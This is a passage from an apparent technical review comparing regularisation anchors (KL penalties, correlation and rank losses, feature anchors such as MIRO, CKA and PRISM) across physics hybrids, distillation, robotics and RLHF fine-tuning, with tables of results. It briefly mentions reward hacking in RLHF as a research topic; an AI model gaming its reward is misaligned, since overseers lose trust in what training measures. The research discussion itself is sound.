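*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* tests this penalty and an alternative, which trains the network so that its predictions stay accurate even after the small change to its weights that harms them most. The reasoning is that a network can make up for a wrong physical parameter only with finely tuned weights, which such a change would disrupt. The table gives the errors in the physical parameter and in the predictions for two of the tasks. In the wind tunnel task, the formula isn't simply added to the network, so the penalty applies to the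 difference between the full model and a version that only rescales the formula.

| Task | Training | Parameter error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum | No penalty | 0.0199 | 0.091 |
| | Penalised correction | 0.0004 | 0.431 |
| | Robust to weight changes | 0.0037 | 0.082 |
| Real wind tunnel | No penalty | 0.696 | 53.1 |
| | Penalised difference | 0.044 | 52.8 |
| | Robust to weight changes | 0.019 | 50.9 |

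In the wind tunnel experiment, the prediction errors differ by about 4%, but the parameter error is 37 times larger without a penalty than with the robust method. The true parameter is unknown, so the parameter error is measured against a value suggested by the dataset's makers. Even so, a model can evidently predict well while using its physical component incorrectly. The lower errors in the ocean and vegetation studies therefore don't by themselves show that those models are physically consistent.

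In the pendulum experiment, anchoring with a strong divergence penalty gave an almost exact estimate of the frequency but raised prediction error nearly fivefold. The formula leaves out friction, and the penalty probably kept the network from correcting for it.

Another way to protect the formula is to change how the two parts are fitted. Suppose the true relation is 2a + b, the formula is θa with θ unknown, and b tends to rise one for one with a. Fitting the formula first gives θ = 3, because the fit attributes b's effect to a. In *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression and dynamical systems*, Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts (2023) begin with a flexible model that uses all the inputs. For each value of a, they average that model's predictions over the observed values of b. If the model has learned the relation well, the averages follow 2a plus a constant,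 and fitting the formula to them gives θ = 2. They then fit the learned part to what remains and repeat the procedure. This method needs no penalty weight, but it assumes that the formula's inputs and the other inputs contribute separately.

Without such assumptions, the data may not determine the physical part. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) shows that simple hybrids of this type, which learn to generate data, can't in general recover their physical parameters uniquely. It proposes meta-learning (training across many related tasks) as a remedy.

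*PILA* (She, Blake and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) limits the form of the correction instead of its size. Its network takes as input the light from a forest in 11 satellite bands and estimates variables such as leaf area and chlorophyll. A physical model converts those estimates back into a spectrum, and a learned correction adds what the physical model misses. In the forest tests, every correction had to be a mixture of two patterns across the 11 bands. The idea comes from LoRA, a method of fine-tuning language models that restricts weight changes in the same way.

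The researchers compared PILA with an earlier hybrid that had a more flexible correction and several penalties. The earlier model reproduced the spectra of Austrian forests slightly better, but its estimates of the physical variables were often at the limits of their allowed ranges. They then checked both methods against ground measurements from 42 sites in Wytham Woods, England. The errors below are average absolute errors after scaling.

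| Variable | Earlier hybrid | PILA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf chlorophyll | 0.160 | 0.097 | 39% |
| Vegetation cover | 0.207 | 0.121 | 42% |
| Canopy leaf area | 0.249 | 0.159 | 36% |
| Undergrowth leaf area | 0.515 | 0.366 | 29% |

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in error as 40–71%, but those figures are how much higher the earlier model's errors were than PILA's. Lower error against ground measurements is stronger evidence that PILA preserved the physics than lower error on the satellite data would be. PILA still estimated the average canopy leaf area index at 2.7, compared with a measured average of 3.4. She and colleagues attribute this partly to the physical model, because its predicted spectrum doesn't change much with leaf area under some conditions.

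## Matching correlations instead of probabilities: evidence from distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is a small model that costs less to run. The teacher stays frozen, so it serves as a reference model and the imitation loss serves as an anchor. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) similarly describes the usual KL loss as regularisation towards the teacher, alongside a separate term that fits the correct labels.

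Distillation also allows the comparison that the ocean study lacked. Researchers can replace KL with a correlation loss, keep the teacher, student and data the same, and see which loss produces the better student.

### Pearson correlation in place of KL

Huang and colleagues designed their method, DIST, for image classifiers, which give every image a probability for each class. If u and v are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, the loss is the Pearson distance

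d(u, v) = 1 − ρ(u, v), with ρ(u, v) = Σ (u_j − ū)(v_j − v̄) / √(Σ (u_j − ū)² Σ (v_j − v̄)²).

DIST applies this distance in two loss terms. The cross-class term compares the two models' probabilities for all classes on one image. The cross-image term compares their probabilities for one class, such as "cat", over a batch of images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, each term has twice the weight of the loss on the correct labels.

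Strictly speaking, only the cross-image term is a dependence anchor, because it is computed across many inputs. The cross-class term can be computed from a single image, as KL can, but more students count as a perfect match under it than under KL.

As before, shifts and positive rescaling have no effect on this loss, while reversing u raises it from 0 to 2. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the only way the student can change its probabilities on a single image without changing the loss is to move them all proportionally towards or away from equal shares.

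Suppose the teacher gives an image probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "plane". The table compares three students and uses forward KL, the traditional direction in distillation. The last column gives Spearman's correlation, which is computed from the ranks of the probabilities instead of their values.

| Student | Cat | Dog | Plane | KL (nats) | Pearson distance | Spearman distance |
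|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Dog and plane swapped | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 2.40 | 2 | 2 |

The hesitant student has about seven times the KL of the student that swaps dog and plane, but almost the same Pearson distance. If the hesitant student's probabilities were 0.39, 0.308 and 0.302, its Pearson distance would be exactly zero.

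With only two classes, the cross-class term is nearly useless. Two points always lie on a line, so the correlation is 1 whenever both models favour the same class. A student that refuses a request 51% of the time would correlate perfectly with a teacher that refuses it 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DIST is less effective on two-class tasks.

### Whether a stronger teacher widens the gap

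Huang and colleagues argue that a small student cannot reproduce a strong teacher's probabilities, and that trying to interferes with learning the labels. If so, DIST's advantage over KL should grow as the teacher gets stronger. They tested this on ImageNet using ResNet-18 as the student, an 18-layer network that reaches 69.76% accuracy without a teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student with KL | Student with DIST | Gap |
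|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.31% | 71.21% | 72.07% | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 71.35% | 72.12% | 0.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 71.09% | 72.08% | 0.99 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 71.12% | 72.24% | 1.12 |

The gap does grow, but only by about a quarter of a point from the weakest teacher to the strongest. For a 34-layer student, it rose from 0.33 to 0.55 points.

Some of the gap comes from choices other than replacing KL with correlation. Distillation often divides both models' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a temperature, which flattens the probabilities. The KL results above used a temperature of 4. At a temperature of 1, KL reached 71.49% with the ResNet-34 teacher, which closes a third of the gap. KL also lacked a cross-image term, and adding one raised its accuracy to 71.62%. Replacing KL with correlation in both terms therefore added 0.45 points.

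The correlation loss also did better without any labels, with the student reaching 70.65% with DIST and 68.12% with KL. The DIST student beat the same network trained on the labels alone.

The contrast was sharper with a modern training recipe. When the teacher was a ResNet-50 with 80.1% accuracy, three of four students did worse with KL than without a teacher, while all four improved with DIST. With the strongest teacher, at 86.3%, DIST beat KL by 0.2 points for one student and 0.8 for the other, so the gap was not largest with the strongest teacher.

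Later results further weaken the case for matching correlations. In *VanillaKD*, Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with longer training and more heavily altered images. When ResNet-34 taught ResNet-18, DIST's lead over KL shrank to 0.06 points. With a ResNet-50 student and a teacher with 88.39% accuracy, DIST was 0.19 points behind KL after 300 passes through the data, 0.04 ahead after 600 and 0.45 behind after 1,200.

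DIST kept its lead over KL on CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 training images. After Hao and colleagues trained ten times as long as usual, it was still ahead by 2.17 points for one pair of models and 1.79 for another. Correlation's advantage therefore seems to depend more on scarce data than on a strong teacher. This is mildly encouraging for geoscience, where datasets are far smaller.

### Spearman and Kendall

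Pearson correlation gives little weight to the order of unlikely classes, as the swapped student shows. *Efficient and Robust Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that students on CIFAR-100 could have a high Pearson correlation with their teacher but almost no rank correlation. The paper's loss combines Pearson correlation with Spearman rank correlation, giving Spearman four times the weight on images where the teacher is confident and reversing the weights where the teacher is unsure.

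The combination beat DIST on 11 of 12 model pairs on CIFAR-100, for example by 76.89% to 76.16%. On ImageNet, with ResNet-34 teaching ResNet-18, it reached 72.02%, about the same as the 72.07% that Huang and colleagues reported for Pearson correlation alone.

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of classes that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For the student that swaps dog and plane, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (Guan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the abrupt change from one order to the other with a smooth curve, so that gradient descent can use τ.

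They point out that a student with a lower KL can give a worse answer. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 to three classes, and the first class is correct. A student with 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10 has a KL of only 0.008 nats but chooses the wrong class. A student with 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31 chooses the correct class, although its KL is 0.13 nats.

For five pairs of models on CIFAR-100, the ranking loss alone beat KL alone by 0.34 to 1.53 points. Using both added another 0.32 to 0.49 points, so Guan and colleagues recommend the ranking loss as a supplement to KL. *AgriKD* (Le, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) likewise adds DIST's correlation loss to KL and other terms to train a small classifier of leaf diseases.

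### Language models

Most of this work concerns images. For language models, nearly all the common losses that *WASD* (2026) lists are divergences, including forward KL, reverse KL and versions that mix the teacher's and student's distributions. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the field has shifted towards reverse KL because it has performed better, but adds that reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher's less likely tokens poorly.

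The clearest test of ranking against probabilities comes from Han, Wu and Huang (2026), in *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation*. The student writes a response, and at each position the teacher ranks its own eight most probable next tokens. If z₁ and z₂ are the student's logits for two neighbouring tokens in that ranking, the loss is

−log σ(z₁ − z₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The loss is small when the student gives the higher-ranked token a clearly higher score. The teacher's probabilities affect the loss only by determining the order. The comparison method used the same eight tokens but matched their probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but symmetric.

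All the models are from the Qwen3 family, with model sizes given in billions of parameters. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Matching probabilities | Matching order | Gain from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 14 | 61.5% | 60.9% | 63.2% | 2.3 |
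| 1.7 | 4 | 37.7% | 38.0% | 40.9% | 2.9 |
| 1.7 | 8 | 37.7% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 14 | 37.7% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 0.3 |

Matching the teacher's ranking beat matching its probabilities in all six cases, and matching probabilities made the 4-billion-parameter student slightly worse than before. Three other ranking losses also beat probability matching when Han and colleagues tried them on one pair, so the result doesn't depend on the exact formula. The gain was smallest, however, where the teacher and student differed most in size, which is the opposite of what the argument about strong teachers predicts. Han and colleagues suggest that even the ranking becomes hard to reproduce when the teacher is so much larger.

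The probability-matching runs may also have been at a disadvantage. They all used a temperature of 1, but in short trials the best temperature was 0.25 for the 8-to-1.7 pair and 2 for the 4-to-1.7 pair, the two pairs with the largest gains. Ranking has the practical advantage of not needing this tuning, because temperature never changes the order.

With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, training on rankings left the student further from the teacher's probabilities than training on probabilities did, but closer to the teacher's ranking. The smallest student also moved several times further from its starting point when it learned from rankings than when it learned from probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter student moved less with rankings, so a ranking loss doesn't always allow more change.

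Other recent methods also use rankings. In *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), the student proposes several next tokens and the teacher ranks them. In *ALRA*, Quang, Quang and colleagues (2026) train small language models from scratch with a divergence plus a term for relations between pairs of likely tokens. Over nine tests, their two students averaged 0.94 and 0.83 points more than the best competing distillation method. They also changed the divergence, so the gain can't be attributed to the pairwise term alone.

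### What carries over to fine-tuning

The main argument for relaxing KL in distillation is that the student is too small to match its teacher. This doesn't apply to RLHF, where the policy usually starts as an exact copy of the reference and could match it perfectly. The goals also differ, since a student normally starts out worse than its teacher and improves by becoming more like it, while a fine-tuned model is meant to surpass its reference.

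A ranking anchor would let the policy become more confident in the reference's first choice without penalty, but would penalise it for correcting that choice when it is wrong. Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If the first answer is right, the policy could raise its probability to 0.99 without changing the order. Rank correlation would not penalise this, although the reverse KL would be about 0.64 nats. If the second answer is right, the policy has to rank it above the first. Swapping their probabilities gives a reverse KL of only 0.02 nats, but lowers Kendall's τ from 1 to 0.33.

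The loss that Han and colleagues use has another drawback as an anchor. It keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so, unlike KL, it would push the policy to become more confident than the reference even when the two start out identical and there is no reward. For neighbouring tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, its initial slope is 0.44, close to the 0.5 it would have if the two were tied. Pearson distance avoids this problem because it is already at its minimum when the two models agree.

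The distillation experiments measure the student's accuracy rather than how well it preserves the teacher's behavior. Quang and colleagues cite earlier findings that closer imitation doesn't always produce a more accurate student. A loss can therefore perform better by letting the student depart from the teacher in useful ways, so its success is little evidence that it would keep a refusal rule intact. Han and colleagues did not test safety.

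### The missing experiment in RLHF

No published work appears to replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a correlation, rank or mutual-information penalty against the reference model. Lambert describes KL as the most popular choice in RLHF implementations as of 2026, and adds that many other regularisers have been used in one model and dropped in the next.

The alternatives to a plain KL penalty that researchers do propose don't reward dependence on the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) considers adding a chi-squared term to KL, which gives another divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) regularises the training gradients instead, and reports better results than with a KL penalty or no penalty.

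Reinforcement learning does use mutual information, but between other quantities. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) uses the dependence between an agent's actions and its situation, and compares the agent with its own average behaviour. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) limits how much an agent's actions reveal about sensitive information. It also describes earlier work in which the sign of the penalty determined whether agents shared or hid their goals, much as physics-aware kernel learning reversed the sign of a fairness penalty.

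The nearest case is *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024). It fine-tunes a model that explains product recommendations, rewarding mutual information between each explanation and the rating or product feature it should reflect. With that reward alone, training could completely overwrite the original model's behaviour and produce poor text. To prevent this, the paper adds a KL penalty against the original model, so here too a divergence anchor is used to keep the text readable. This doesn't show that a dependence anchor would fail, because the reward measured dependence on ratings and features, not on the original model's outputs.

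## Keeping internal features dependent on the base model

An anchor can act on the numbers inside a model instead of on its outputs. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called features, for every token or image. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the last layer produces 4,096 features per token. The final step, called the head, multiplies these features by a table of weights to score every possible next token.

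Anchoring the features is useful when the new model and the reference have different kinds of output. A network pretrained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes can't supply target probabilities for a task with seven different classes, and a chatbot can't supply them for the movements of a robot arm. Features may also hold knowledge that doesn't show in the outputs on the training prompts, so anchoring only the outputs on those prompts might not protect it.

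### MIRO's bound on mutual information

In *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out to build a dependence anchor on features, called MIRO. They wanted an image classifier trained on some kinds of picture, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, to work on a kind it had never seen, such as sketches. They imagine an oracle model that works on every kind of picture. Training should then maximise the mutual information between the oracle's features Z* and the new model's features Z, while keeping the classification error low.

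Calculating this exactly would require p(Z*|Z), the true distribution of the oracle's features given the new model's. MIRO uses a simpler distribution q as a guess. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the definition of mutual information gives

I(Z*; Z) = E[log q(Z*|Z)] + H(Z*) + E[KL(p(Z*|Z)‖q(Z*|Z))].

H(Z*) is the uncertainty in the oracle's features, and training can't change it. The KL term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Training can raise that bound by making q better at predicting the oracle's features.

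No oracle exists, so Cha and colleagues substitute the features z⁰ of the pretrained model. This loosens the bound by an amount proportional to the largest distance between the pretrained model's features and the oracle's. They take q to be a bell curve for each feature j, with mean μ_j(z) and variance v_j. Apart from constants, the penalty to minimise is the average over inputs of

Σ_j [log v_j + (z⁰_j − μ_j(z))²/v_j].

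The mean encoder μ predicts the reference's features from the new model's. Cha and colleagues set μ to the identity, μ(z) = z, so the penalty is a squared distance between the two models' features, with a learned weight of 1/v_j on each feature. If μ were learned instead, it could undo an inversion or a change of scale, and the penalty would measure how predictable the reference's features are from the new model's.

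For example, if a single feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference, and m is the mean squared difference between its values in the two models, then the best choice of v is m and the bound becomes −½ log m. The table applies this bound to the four changes from the earlier comparison of anchors.

| Change to the feature | True mutual information (nats) | MIRO's lower bound (nats) |
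|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Infinite | −0.69 |
| Shift by 1 | Infinite | 0 |
| Doubling | Infinite | 0 |
| Independent correction, variance 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The first three changes lose no information, but the bound does not reflect this. It ranks the independent correction highest, as average KL did. A mean encoder with one learned multiplier and one learned offset would have captured all the information in every row.

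Cha and colleagues tried more complicated encoders, but these only added computation, probably because the new model starts as a copy of the reference. The two sets of features already match one for one, so an encoder has little to translate. The learned variances do give MIRO some freedom that a plain squared distance lacks. They grew towards the network's output, so the anchor constrained the early layers tightly and let the later ones change.

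MIRO improved accuracy on unseen kinds of picture, averaged over five benchmarks, and it helped most with models pretrained on the largest datasets:

| Pretrained model | Pretraining data | Fine-tuned without an anchor | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million labelled images | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| RegNet | 3.6 billion Instagram images | 68.0% | 74.1% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 400 million captioned images | 61.1% | 73.7% |

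Without an anchor, CLIP performed worse than the ResNet, despite being pretrained on about 300 times as many images. The two larger models benefited from a strong anchor, but strengthening it tended to lower the ResNet's accuracy on cartoons and sketches. Cha and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of such pictures in the ResNet's pretraining data.

The MIRO paper also compares the method with other ways of using the pretrained ResNet. Learning without Forgetting, which anchors the outputs, reached 64.5%, and a penalty on the distance between old and new weights reached 63.6%. Variational information distillation, an earlier method based on a similar bound, reached 63.3%. MIRO's feature anchoring beat output anchoring by 1.4 points, but the task put output anchoring at a disadvantage because the reference's classes differed from those the new model had to learn.

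### What CKA ignores

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a more genuine measure of dependence. It divides the HSIC between two sets of features by the geometric mean of each set's HSIC with itself. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input and one column per feature, each column having an average of zero. With linear kernels,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

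CKA stays at 1 if one adds a constant to any feature, multiplies all the features by the same number, or rotates or reflects the whole set. Reflections include swapping two features and flipping the sign of one. These invariances make sense for comparing separately trained networks, whose features have no common order, but they are risky in an anchor. Suppose one feature is high for cats and another for dogs, and training swaps them. A frozen head would then label every cat a dog, but CKA would still be 1.

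CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Suppose a model gives four inputs the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and training adds a third feature with the values 10, −10, −10 and 10. If the head doesn't use the third feature, every output stays the same, but CKA drops from 1 to 0.01 because the new feature accounts for nearly all the variation in the features.

Most researchers use CKA to measure change after training rather than to limit it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used CKA to compare each layer of four language models before and after fine-tuning, and found the largest changes in the later layers. This agrees with the variances that MIRO learned.

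### PRISM's bound on the change in loss

A CKA score doesn't show how much a change in features will hurt performance. In *PRISM*, Lin and Sun (2026) use the linearity of a language model's head to derive a limit on the damage.

Let z be the features for one token and h_k the column of head weights for candidate token k, so that k's score is the product of z and h_k. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p_y that the model gives to the correct token y. Its slope with respect to the features is

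Σ_{k≠y} p_k (h_k − h_y).

The probabilities in this sum add up to at most 1, so the slope can't be steeper than K, the greatest distance between any two columns of the head. Moving the features by a distance D therefore changes the loss by at most K × D. For Llama-3.1-8B, K is 2.61.

Now let Z₀ and Z be the base model's and the fine-tuned model's features for n tokens, with one row per token. If the head stays frozen, the average loss changes by at most K times the square root of ‖Z₀ − Z‖²/n. Expanding the square splits this quantity exactly in two:

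‖Z₀ − Z‖²/n = (ρ₀ − ρ)² + 2ρ₀ρ(1 − Ω).

Here ρ₀ and ρ are the root-mean-square lengths of the rows, so the first term measures a change of scale. Ω is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, divided by ‖Z₀‖ ‖Z‖. The second term, which contains Ω, measures a change of shape. If training also changes the head, the bound has a third term, which measures the difference between the two heads only along the directions in which the features vary.

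The bound is very loose. After Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, its features on the TriviaQA quiz had ρ₀ = 140.9, ρ = 146.9 and Ω = 0.759. The scale term was about 35 and the shape term about 9,960, which gives a limit of 261 nats, but the loss changed by only 2.58 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 128,256 tokens would give a loss of only 11.8 nats, so a limit of 261 is too high to be useful in practice.

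The bound is more useful for ranking models. Its rank correlation with the actual change in loss averaged 0.83 across checkpoints from fine-tuning Llama. For models compressed to fewer bits per weight, the correlation was 0.875, about the same as the 0.899 for CKA.

### The shape term as an anchor

The shape term can also serve as an anchor. Lin and Sun add λ(1 − Ω) to the fine-tuning loss and compute Ω on a small fixed set of texts. Their theorem allows rotating the features before comparing them, and with the best rotation, rotations would not affect Ω, just as they do not affect CKA. The training version leaves out the rotation, partly because the frozen head works with the features in their original positions.

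This makes the penalty much stricter than CKA. It equals half the squared distance between the two feature tables after each is rescaled to length 1, so the only change that doesn't affect it is multiplying all the features by the same positive number. The table shows how the measures respond to changes in the two original features of the four inputs above. The last column is the measure that MIRO uses if all its weights are equal.

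| Change | CKA | Ω | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features doubled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 added to both | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Features swapped | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both inverted | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the first doubled | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Second set to zero | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

By this test, PRISM's shape term and MIRO are closeness anchors, though PRISM's term leaves some freedom in overall scale and MIRO leaves some in the weights. Both penalise inversion heavily. Of the three measures, only CKA behaves like a dependence measure.

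Lin and Sun tested the shape term by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA and measuring how much its loss changed on five other benchmarks. The mean change was 0.843 nats per token without an anchor, 0.764 with replay and 0.681 with the shape term. TriviaQA and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, account for over 90% of the improvement. Even with the shape term, the loss on TriviaQA rose by 2.12 nats, meaning the typical probability of a correct token fell eightfold, compared with thirteenfold without an anchor.

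Replay was a weak baseline in this experiment. It normally rehearses material from earlier training, but here both methods used the same 32 extra examples from the fine-tuning task.

A separate round of experiments with three random seeds included stronger alternatives. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's estimated importance for the old task. L2-SP penalises the squared distance from the starting weights. Layer freezing trained only the top 16 of the model's 32 layers.

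| Method | Mean change in loss on other benchmarks | Loss on the fine-tuning task |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Shape term | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Layer freezing | 0.404 | 0.924 |

The shape term did better than both weight penalties on forgetting and on the new task. Lin and Sun set layer freezing aside because it did worse on the new task than the shape term. But freezing still did better on that task than training with no anchor, and it halved the forgetting. A developer who cares mainly about old abilities might reasonably prefer freezing.

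The shape term did not help in the other three settings. When Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama on BBQ, a test of social bias, the mean change in loss was 0.179 without an anchor and 0.195 with one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the anchor raised Ω from 0.87 to 0.98, but the loss changed by 0.50 instead of 0.35. An anchor can evidently keep features closer to the reference without preserving performance. With Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning hardly changed the features on either task, so there was little for the anchor to prevent.

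None of these comparisons includes a KL penalty, so the experiments do not show whether anchoring features preserves more than anchoring outputs. Adding the penalty would have taken little extra compute, because the base model had already processed the 32 reference texts and its frozen head could have turned the stored features into probabilities.

### Penalising similarity to test causation

Keeping a model's features similar to the reference's is useful only if the similarity helps performance, rather than merely accompanying it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* by reducing the similarity. They taught Qwen3.5-9B to answer science questions and then to use software tools, which lowered its average science accuracy from 60.8% to 56.0%. To recover the lost accuracy, they trained it towards its earlier version with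 reverse KL. In some runs they also penalised the CKA between the two models' last-layer features, so the model was trained to match the earlier version's outputs with less similar features.

| Penalty on CKA | Final CKA | Science accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 2.9 |

The amount regained varied widely across the three random seeds, mostly because the runs had forgotten different amounts to begin with. The stronger penalty had a steadier effect: it lowered final accuracy by between 3.4 and 3.7 points in every seed.

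The penalty also reduced recovery after Liu and colleagues compressed models to four bits per weight. For Gemma-4-12B, the gain in science accuracy fell from 8.1 points to 2.2 under the stronger penalty, in a single run. The KL from the original model's outputs rose from 0.103 to 0.111, so an output anchor would barely have distinguished the two models, even though their accuracies differed by about six points.

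This is evidence that feature similarity has some causal role, but the intervention was extreme. Ordinary recovery raised CKA only from about 0.984 to 0.989, whereas the penalty pushed it below 0.2. Destroying most of the similarity may harm a model for reasons unrelated to why the small rise accompanied recovery. The experiment also doesn't show that rewarding CKA would help. CKA had stayed at about 0.98 even after the model forgot some of its science knowledge, so a reward could raise it only slightly.

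Pruning, which removes weights to shrink a model, gave a different result. After Liu and colleagues pruned 40% of Gemma-4-12B, the same repair raised science accuracy by about 3 points and tool-use accuracy by 9, while CKA fell slightly on both. A model can therefore improve without its features becoming more like the reference's.

### Robot models

The case for anchoring features is strongest in robotics, because fine-tuning replaces text outputs with movements. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm this way to pick up a green mug. When they asked for a pink mug instead, the robot still took the green one in 90% of trials.

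Their anchor runs a frozen copy of the pretrained model on the same images and instructions, and penalises the mean squared difference between the two models' features at every layer. Any change in the features is therefore penalised, even a change in their overall scale. A second training term trains the model to name the direction the arm should move. The table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks that change the wording, objects, layout or lighting after training.

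| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Pretrained model frozen | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Weights held near their starting values | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| Feature anchor | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| Feature anchor and direction naming | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Freezing the pretrained model preserved its features perfectly but gave the worst results, so the features had to change somewhat. The feature anchor allowed that and did better than holding the weights in place. With both terms, the robot picked up the pink mug in every trial but placed it correctly in only 40%.

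Dalal and colleagues used CKA only to measure the outcome. Without an anchor, the CKA between the new and original features for text fell to 0.34 in the last layer, and the model lost 94% of its original accuracy at answering questions about images. With both terms, CKA was 0.91, but the model still lost about 35% of that accuracy, so a high CKA does not guarantee that the model keeps an ability.

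Other robotics teams anchor to a separate vision network instead of a copy of the starting model. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) uses a frozen network that captures how hands handle objects, and divides the features into shared and private parts so that the anchor interferes less with learning movements. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) questions whether standard vision networks are good references for action, since the robot model already has pretrained visual features. Its method still raised average success by 4.6 points over fine-tuning without alignment. A dependence measure such as CKA is more clearly useful with an outside reference, because the two networks' features have no common order, so a direct squared difference between them would be meaningless.

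## Does staying close in KL preserve abilities and safety?

A small KL guarantees similar behavior only on the prompts where developers measure it, and most of the abilities and refusals they want to keep concern other prompts. Only experiments can show whether a model that stays close to the reference on the new task also stays close on those prompts.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded success and used no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding, and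 tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

How much a model forgets depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new and old tasks. As the new skill improved, scores on old tasks stayed nearly level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was sharpest in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. Supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

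To look for the cause, the team switched to a three-layer network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways.

Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network initially gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and the odd labels a total of 0.10. The table shows three ways the network could always be right. The first two match labelling schemes that the team used for supervised fine-tuning. The table uses reverse KL because forward KL would be infinite for all three.

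| Labels for an even digit | Reverse KL from the original network (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.02 |
| All five even labels, equally often | 0.11 |

When the team plotted forgetting of the clothing task against forward KL on the digits, the results from all training methods followed a single curve. The next table gives the R² of a fitted curve for each measure of change.

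| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

For the language models, forward KL gave an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Even so, developers can compute this predictor from the new task alone, without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

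### Whether KL is the cause

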